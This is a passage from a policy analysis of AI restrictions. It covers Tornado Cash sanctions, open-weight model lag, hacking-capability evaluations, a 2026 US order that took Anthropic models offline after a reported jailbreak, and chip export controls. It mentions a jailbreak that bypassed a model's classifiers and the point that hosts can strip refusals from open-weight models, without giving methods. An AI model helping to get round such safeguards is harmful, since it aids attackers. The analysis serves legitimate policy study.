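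Two other studies suggest that small obstacles work best on people who had little interest in what was blocked to begin with. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free VPN access. Nearly half never used it, and the others spent almost no time on foreign news sites. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Roberts found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018) that many Instagram users responded by getting VPNs, and that some then joined other blocked sites, such as Twitter and Facebook. A sudden ban on an AI model that millions use every day could likewise teach many of them where to find unrestricted ones.

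### Sanctions on software that nobody could switch off

In 2022 the United States tried to restrict a program that had no operator. Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a public record of cryptocurrency payments that thousands of computers maintain. Anyone who learns which address on Ethereum belongs to a person can follow that person's payments. Tornado Cash hides the trail by mixing many people's money:

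1. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool of deposits of the same size.
2. The user's computer generates a secret number and sends the pool a scrambled version of it.
3. Later, the user proves to the pool that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one.
4. The pool pays the same amount to a new address.

If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. The program's privacy therefore depends on how many people use it.

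Small programs on Ethereum, called smart contracts, carry out these steps automatically. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or remove the contracts that run the pools, so no company could shut Tornado Cash down when the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) blacklisted it on 8 August 2022. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with it. OFAC claimed that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers (WorldECR, 2025).

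The contracts kept running, but using them became harder. The main websites went offline, major wallet programs disabled access or displayed warnings, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked related transfers. *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a 2024 staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, measured the effect on Ethereum through December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and deposits and withdrawals together fell by 72%. New addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to 70.

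Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, reported a steeper fall, of more than 90% within a month, on Ethereum and two other blockchains. This probably overstates the change on Ethereum. They give a pre-sanctions average of more than 3,800 deposits a week, which would add up to about half a million. But they counted only about 202,000 deposits in the whole period to June 2025, which fits the lower average in the Fed study.

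The studies also differ on how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that all but the largest pool held more, on average, after the sanctions than before. They concluded that the program still offered useful privacy, though less than it had with more users. Cristodaro and colleagues say the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. But their own counts of deposits and withdrawals imply a loss of roughly a quarter, from just over 200,000 ether before the sanctions to about 148,000 in June 2025.

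Neither study could show how much laundering the sanctions stopped, because the researchers could not see who owned an address and most foreigners were free to keep using the program. Cristodaro and colleagues also could not measure how many people had switched to other ways of hiding payments. The hackers who had prompted the sanctions could still withdraw their money, because the contracts paid anyone who proved they knew a valid secret.

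Even software without an operator depended on a few firms. Firms called block builders choose which payments go into each new block of the Ethereum record. At first, many continued to include Tornado Cash payments. After a trial court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped, according to Brownworth and colleagues. Among the major builders, Titan Builder then handled nearly all the remaining Tornado Cash payments. The timing suggests that many builders had been waiting to learn whether the sanctions were legal.

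The Tornado Cash case probably overstates how much friction could reduce the use of a downloaded AI model. Each person who abandoned Tornado Cash reduced the privacy of those who stayed, which gave them a reason to leave too. A model works just as well when other people stop using it, and someone who runs it at home doesn't need a block builder to approve each request.

### The ruling and the prosecutions

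Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury and won on appeal in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that property must be something a person can own. He reasoned that nobody could own the pool contracts because nobody could change them, remove them or keep others from using them. The court did not consider free speech because the users did not appeal their loss on that argument in the trial court. Willett called the government's concerns about laundering legitimate and noted that Congress could update the 1977 law. His reasoning may not protect model weights, since a company that publishes a model usually still claims rights in it.

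The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its blacklist on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Three months later, use had not recovered. The original users may have found alternatives or still feared prosecution, since the government continued to pursue one of the developers.

US authorities arrested Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, in August 2023. Two years later a jury convicted him of running an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion, which carry a combined maximum of about 40 years. Prosecutors want to try him again on those two charges, and the judge has set the retrial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman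 Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). When she set that date in August 2026, she had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering.

At an April 2026 hearing for Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm, the judge asked whether merely creating the program was a crime. A prosecutor said no but suggested that maintaining it could be, Crypto Valley Journal reports in *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The government argues that Storm kept updating the program and earned millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. His lawyers reply that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent. They rely on a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for its customers' music piracy.

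If the government's theory succeeds, it will be easier to prosecute people who run or profit from a service than people who only publish a file. A developer who releases a model's weights and does nothing more would be harder to prosecute than Storm. Still, the threat of years in court may discourage programmers from working on such projects, even if the charges eventually fail.

### Counting harm instead of attempts

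Tornado Cash lost most of its traffic, but use can fall much more than harm does. In the invented example below, the people who would misuse a tool fall into three groups, and a ban stops a different share of each.

| Group | People | Harm each would cause | Total harm | Share stopped | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 90% | 90,000 |
| Skilled | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
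| Determined | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |
| All | 101,010 | | 1,110,000 | 89.5% | 144,000 |

The ban prevents 89.5% of the attempts but only 13% of the harm, because the determined users would cause 90% of the harm and the ban hardly affects them. Suppose instead that the ban stops the same people, but each determined user would cause only 100 units of harm. The total would then be 111,000 units, of which the ban would prevent 94,050, or about 85%.

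Even the 13% is only an average that includes half a person giving up, which is 5% of the ten determined users. If each of them independently has a 5% chance of giving up, there is a 60% chance that none do. In that case the ban prevents only about 8% of the harm.

Sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) are closer to the version in which determined users cause 100 units of harm each, because many people make them and each causes a limited share of the total. A weapon that could start a pandemic is closer to the version in the table. Even if a ban had a 90% chance of stopping each of the ten determined users, there would be a 65% chance that at least one got the model. That person would still have to make the weapon, so other safeguards, such as checks on orders for dangerous genetic material, could matter more than the ban.

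Friction can still be useful against catastrophes. In the example, the ban prevents 144,000 units of harm when the determined users are extremely dangerous and 94,050 when they are not, because a small percentage cut in a huge risk can prevent more harm than a large percentage cut in a modest one. But a government that relied on the ban alone would leave most of the huge risk in place.

The example also assumes that the groups don't affect each other. But if a skilled user packages the banned tool as a simple app, the ban might stop only 45% of casual users instead of 90%. In the version where determined users cause 100 units of harm each, the ban would then reduce harm by 44% instead of 85%. Officials would have to keep finding and removing such apps to preserve the ban's effect.

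### Time to prepare

A restriction that everyone eventually gets round may still be useful if defenders prepare in the meantime. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). It is the time between a leading model first gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Toner expects such abilities to spread whatever governments do, so she would use the time to strengthen society's defences.

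*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts those defences into ways to avoid harmful use, defend against it when it happens, and remedy the damage afterwards. Against cyberattacks, a government could prosecute people who sell attack tools, software companies could fix flaws, and hospitals could keep backups to recover quickly.

The value of a delay depends on how long these preparations take and when they start. Suppose defenders need nine months to prepare for a new kind of attack. If they start when the ability first appears and a restriction keeps it from attackers for six months, they are exposed for three months instead of nine. If a rival publishes an equally capable model after two months, they are exposed for seven. If they don't start until attackers have the model, they are exposed for the full nine months, however long the delay was.

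Anthropic tried to use such a delay in April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software, to a selected group called Project Glasswing before it offered a similar model to the public. In June it took both the public model, Fable 5, and the newer Mythos 5 offline to comply with the US export order. The June article *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that a large group of cybersecurity leaders called the order misguided. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told its reporters he expected other models to match Anthropic's within months, and open-source ones slightly later.

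The government later revoked the order. OODA Loop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* argues that restrictions of this kind "can only ever be a temporary solution". It cites early research suggesting that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, may match leading American models on cybersecurity. If so, the order barely delayed attackers, while defenders who relied on Anthropic's models lost access while they were offline. Project Glasswing made better use of a similar delay because it gave defenders the model first.

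Defenders can do little to prevent some harms, however much time they have. A person whose photographs are already online, for example, cannot do much to stop someone from making deepfakes of them. Delay can still give lawmakers time to pass penalties and websites time to set up ways to report fakes. The delay is worthless if nobody uses it, or if the people most likely to do harm already have the model.

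### What friction costs

When a tool becomes harder to use, law-abiding people also give it up, often first, because they don't want to break the law. One of the people who sued over Tornado Cash had used it to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. Another started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency accounts to his home address. Willett notes that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixing services in 2022 had ties to laundering, so about three-quarters had no known ties to it. After the sanctions, Americans with money in the pools needed a government licence to withdraw it legally.

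These losses can outweigh the harm prevented. In the invented example, suppose the ban also takes a benefit worth 0.1 units from each of a million lawful users, a total loss of 100,000 units. The ban is still worthwhile in the version where it cuts harm by only 13%, because that prevents 144,000 units of harm, but not in the version where it cuts harm by 85%, which prevents 94,050. To judge a ban, a government therefore needs to know how serious the misuse is and how many people use the tool lawfully, as well as what percentage of misuse the ban stops.

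A restriction can also weaken defence. Security teams use the same models as attackers to find flaws, and they are more likely than attackers to obey a ban. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, asks in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* whether a restriction reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer". Exemptions for defenders reduce this harm, but officials then have to decide who qualifies. A large bank can apply for access more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software.

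Users who lose one supplier may find a less careful one. Cristodaro and colleagues warn that the sanctions may have pushed people towards less transparent ways of hiding payments, although they could not measure this. If a rule makes a served AI model too restrictive or expensive, some customers will download one that nobody monitors. Banning Chinese open models could also send users to less visible sources. The restriction would then reduce recorded misuse but make the remaining misuse harder to detect.

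A law that officials rarely enforce can lose its effect. People who see others break it without consequence learn that they are unlikely to get caught, and the chance of getting caught deters people most. Officials can also enforce a widely ignored law only against people they dislike for other reasons. A government that cannot search private computers would do better to enforce a narrow rule against companies that sell access to dangerous tools than to ban possession, because it would catch almost nobody who broke the ban.

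## Is frontier AI distributed as files or served from data centres?

The most capable AI models are served from data centres, while anyone can download models that are a few months behind. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models within hours. Four days later a Chinese company published the weights of a strong model that nobody can switch off. The order's effect depends on how close the two companies' models were in capability, and on who could run the downloadable one.

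### The leading models in December 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best served and open-weight models on 3 December. The best served model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points on the index of test results that Raschka used. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers can use that model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a few American companies control nearly all access to it.

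In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found much the same ranking on another index, with served models in the top four places and open-weight models in the next four.

Many developers distribute some models as files and serve others from data centres. Google serves its Gemini models and publishes smaller ones called Gemma. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI listed Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. In early December Amazon published its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

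A model can also go from being served to being distributed as files. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a served model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed reports that it has since published them. Before publication, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model or changed its safeguards for everyone.

### How far behind are the downloadable models?

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best served model and in a downloadable one. In May 2026 Epoch AI put it at four months on average. Its index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks. The calculation has four steps:

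1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, take the best open-weight model available.
2. Find the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that one.
3. Count the days between the two dates.
4. Average the result over the whole period.

The lag depends heavily on what "clearly better" means. Every score is uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if it lost the rest. If catching up instead requires a higher score, the average lag grows to six months.

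Epoch also found that the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. That makes the stricter figure look more realistic than the four months in Epoch's headline.

Raschka used a simpler method, comparing the date each open-weight model became available with the launch date of the earliest public served model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had launched 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared since. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Measuring the lag only on release days makes open-weight models look closer to served models than they are for most of the year.

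Most of these figures are shorter than the older estimate of six months to a year, but they may understate how far open-weight models lag. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Epoch also leaves out models with too few public results, and the leading companies sometimes don't release their best models.

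The newsletter Interconnects criticises how Epoch and the US government test models. Both give each model a simple set-up with a fixed budget, whereas programmers use models inside tools such as Claude Code, and developers train models to work in those tools. The simple set-up makes the comparison uniform, but the results may not predict which model does better work for a paying customer.

A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in capability. Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. With that lag, the best served model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. The difference matters little for writing a short program, but it could determine whether an automated cyberattack reaches its target.

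### The lag in cyberattack skills

Much of the alarm in 2026 was about hacking, so an average over science questions and school mathematics is a poor guide to the danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, tested only hacking and found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

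The test included 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. A data analyst with little security knowledge could attempt the easiest, while the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, performed about as well as the best models of four months earlier.

The institute also tested models on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. This is weaker evidence because the institute had few such networks. The tests also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

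The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up to them.

Price is another reason the lag may understate the threat. Every model had the same limit on tokens (pieces of words), but at advertised prices a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus, and repetition might make up for some of the missing skill.

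These results came too early to show how quickly open-weight models would follow the large jump in hacking ability that served models made in April 2026. Later tests suggest that open-weight models have not yet caught up. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

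The testers also measured whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious result, running any code on the target, which the best American models managed for 20 flaws on average. Counting partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while The Decoder puts the average for the leading American models at 76.2%. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. Epoch used different tests from the British institute, so the higher figure does not prove that the lag has grown.

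A model that lags behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did so for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What it takes to run the file

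A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often train with 16 bits per parameter, and users can round the numbers to eight or four bits to save space, though this loses some accuracy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at four bits each it takes up 1.4 terabytes. Downloading that takes about three hours at one gigabit per second.

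Running it is harder, because the numbers have to be in memory that a processor can read very quickly. Data centres use specialised chips called accelerators, and a common type has 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Download at 1 gigabit per second | Hardware needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 18 accelerators |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 118 GB | 16 minutes | 2 accelerators |
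| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | 8 minutes | 1 accelerator |
| A 30-billion-parameter model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 2 minutes | 1 consumer graphics card |

Running Kimi K3 takes at least 18 accelerators, which leave only 40 gigabytes of memory for the text the model is working on. Servers commonly hold eight accelerators each, so an operator would probably use three servers. At eight bits per parameter, the minimum rises to 35 accelerators.

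Someone without accelerators can run a model by reading its weights from an ordinary disk, but slowly. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for any one token, though which ones it uses varies from token to token. At four bits per parameter, that means reading about 11 gigabytes per token. This takes about four milliseconds on an accelerator that reads 3,000 gigabytes per second, but over two seconds on a disk that reads five gigabytes per second. A 1,000-token answer from the disk would take more than half an hour, which may be tolerable for one question but not for an automated attack that uses millions of tokens.

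Smaller models can run on home computers. A 30-billion-parameter model fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card, with room left for its working text. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer cards matched the performance of the best models within a year. The finding comes from benchmarks, and small models may fall short on long tasks that the benchmarks do not cover. If the pattern holds, home computers will by mid-2027 run models with many of the abilities that the best served models had in mid-2026.

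The hardware barrier therefore adds to the lag. In the months after someone publishes the weights of a very large model, a company, a government or a well-funded gang can run it, but a casual user cannot run it at home. Renting hardware lowers the barrier.

### Who runs open-weight models?

Most users of a large open-weight model don't need to download it, because cloud companies host copies and sell access by the token. Epoch's database, for example, records tests of Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and of GLM-4.7 through Together, both American hosts. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but exempts organisations that use it internally.

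CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the US government testing centre downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it rented. An open-weight model run this way resembles a served one, since the cloud company can close the customer's account. But closing the account does not delete the file, which the customer can move to another host.

Nobody has a complete count of how much AI work runs on each kind of model, and the available figures conflict. OpenRouter is a service that sends developers' requests to the model they choose. According to UA.News, citing CNBC, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of OpenRouter's tokens and American ones for 19% in the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June.

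American models lead Chinese ones on consumer measures. UA.News cites figures from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, showing that American models received more than 90% of the traffic to US and Chinese AI websites in August 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 they had 81% of app downloads.

These numbers cover different groups of users. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch models often, while a large company is more likely to buy directly from Anthropic or a cloud provider. Website and app figures mostly reflect people chatting with a well-known assistant. They exclude API requests and anything run on a private machine.

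Counting tokens also exaggerates the importance of cheap models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists an output price of $4.40 per million tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. A customer who spent $50 on output from each would get 92% of their tokens from GLM-5.2. On OpenRouter as a whole, paid tokens grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending grew 7.6-fold.

A laboratory's country is also not a reliable guide to whether its models are open-weight, since Chinese companies serve some closed models and American ones publish some weights. Every request on OpenRouter goes to a model that some company is serving, so the figures may show that developers like open-weight models, but not that they run the files themselves.

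Download counts are better evidence on that question, but they don't settle it. One company may download the same file every time it starts a new server, while another may download it once and serve a million customers. Download counts also don't show whether anyone ran the model. And some of the most popular files on Hugging Face are small models far from the frontier, such as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, which received over 13,000 "likes" in its first month.

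In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built annual revenue of more than $65 billion. By contrast, they say, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, who were to use it to find and repair flaws in software.

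At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The department cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

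The order was aimed at foreigners and did not mention American customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans using Mythos 5 for defence, and left its older models running. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had surfaced 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, had found it. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the method was supposed to give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos.

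Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several of them, including its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for outsiders to check.

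The White House wanted a quick settlement. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so Fable 5 could return. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

According to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Anthropic accepted conditions that it look for security risks and fix them, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic's own account adds that officials will be able to test its most advanced models and their safeguards before launch, using computing power the company provides. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft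 a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often than before, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Because Fable 5 is served from data centres, the fix reached all its customers at once.

OpenAI faced a similar limit without a published order. The White House asked it to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few government-approved partners. Dawn reports that OpenAI agreed to let officials approve every customer but said this process should not become the long-term default. The government could make this request because OpenAI still held the only copies of the weights.

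### Did GLM-5.2 make the order pointless?

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline. Dawn reported that GLM-5.2 performed nearly as well as the leading American models on several benchmarks, and that the order had increased interest in open models. Blocking foreigners' access to Fable 5 would have achieved nothing if they could download an equivalent.

Measurements from the American testing centre do not support the idea that the models were equivalent. Its report leaves out Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April.

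| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was far behind in the hacking and programming tests, and on the browser flaws it scored little more than a third as much as Mythos Preview. The science questions can barely separate the four models, which all score above 90%, so those results alone could suggest that GLM-5.2 had caught up. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) includes a snapshot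 from 17 June that shows GLM-5.2 with 51 points on a general index and Fable 5 with 60.

GLM-5.2 therefore could not replace Mythos, and early suggestions that it matched the best American models at hacking were wrong. Kimi K3 was still well behind those models a month later. During those 18 days, the order did keep foreigners from using capabilities they could not get by downloading a model.

It is less clear whether the order kept them from anything dangerous. Mythos 5 was already limited to trusted partners, so the order mattered mainly for Fable 5, where its value depended on what the jailbreak made possible. If the method gave full access to Mythos-level skills, the shutdown closed a serious gap until Anthropic could repair it. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have obtained the same help from several older models that stayed online. In that case the order prevented very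 little, because of those older models and not because of GLM-5.2.

Safeguards also affect which model is more useful to an attacker. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure their hacking skills, but ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a browser flaw. Anyone who hosts a copy can also remove its refusals. A hacker without a working jailbreak might therefore have got more help from GLM-5.2 than from Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was more capable.

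Eighteen days is also short compared with a lag of four to seven months. The government used the time to get one jailbreak fixed and to obtain promises about later models. A longer shutdown would have delayed attackers more, but it would also have kept the best tools from defenders. Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into its network, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

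For ordinary customers, GLM-5.2 was a more plausible substitute. A company that wants programming help may accept a model several months behind if it costs less and nobody can withdraw it. Dawn quotes the co-founder of a music start-up who relied on Fable 5 and began to see open models as an alternative when it disappeared. There is little evidence of how many customers switched. The American companies' share on OpenRouter began falling long before the order, so the order cannot explain most of the decline.

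The lag could also grow if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider Mythos-level models risky, China will not want them to be open either. Until then, each shutdown of a served model gives its customers a reason to try an open-weight one.

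## Can governments control the computing power that training needs?

Nobody can take back Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, but the companies that trained them needed large numbers of specialised chips and will need more for their successors. A government that limits a developer's computing power, or compute, may therefore be able to delay the developer's next model. The United States has tried to do this to Chinese developers since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. By then smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand restricted chips into China.

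### Why chips are easier to control than software

AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons:

1. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power.
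2. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm.
3. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they are.
4. A few companies control its supply.

Satellite images can show a data centre, but they are of limited use to regulators because they can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or recommending videos. To find out, regulators would need the operator to monitor its customers' work and report it, which raises privacy concerns.

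Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate the use of AI as well, but doubt this would be enough to prevent the worst harms, because nobody could find every copy of a finished model.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns on silicon using extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres when Sastry and colleagues wrote, although Google's own chips have since become a serious alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

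Server makers then build the chips into computers, and data-centre operators buy those computers or rent them out. This end of the chain has many more companies, and their products are easier to hide. An ultraviolet lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running, but a smuggler can relabel a server and ship it through a third country.

### How many chips does a leading model take?

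Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used for training, but it spends part of its time waiting for data, so assume it averages 4 × 10¹⁴.

1. Dividing 10²⁶ by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip.
2. That is about 69 million chip-hours.
3. There are 2,400 hours in 100 days, so finishing in that time takes about 29,000 chips.

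Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, training an equally good model after two years takes a ninth as much, or about 3,200 chips for 100 days.

| Assumptions | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Today, 100 days | 29,000 |
| Today, 200 days | 14,500 |
| In two years, if the compute needed halves each year | 7,200 |
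| In two years, if it falls to a third each year | 3,200 |
| In two years, if it falls to a third each year and chips are twice as fast | 1,600 |

The rate of algorithmic improvement matters most over time because it compounds. It is also the hardest to measure, since a new method may help more with some tasks than others, or only in large training runs. A developer can also make do with fewer chips by training for longer.

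These gains make fixed legal thresholds outdated. After two years the example needs only 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and about five weeks later it falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Governments also have more chips to track. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

A limit on chips therefore works better for keeping a rival behind than for keeping everyone from a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen. A developer with 29,000 chips can use the improved methods too, so a rival with 3,200 stays behind, and the limit may work for years. But the limit only delays people from gaining the dangerous ability until training becomes cheap enough.

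### What governments had in place by December 2026

| Tool | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US licences for selling advanced chips to Chinese companies | In force, with frequent changes |
| US licences for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies abroad | In force since 19 November |
| Checks on who owns a data centre's customers | Part of the rule on renting |
| Location or inventory tracking for exported chips | In a bill, not yet law |
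| Tighter limits on chipmaking machines | In a bill, not yet law |
| Extra duties for models above a compute threshold | In force in the EU |
| International chip registry or inspections | Proposed |

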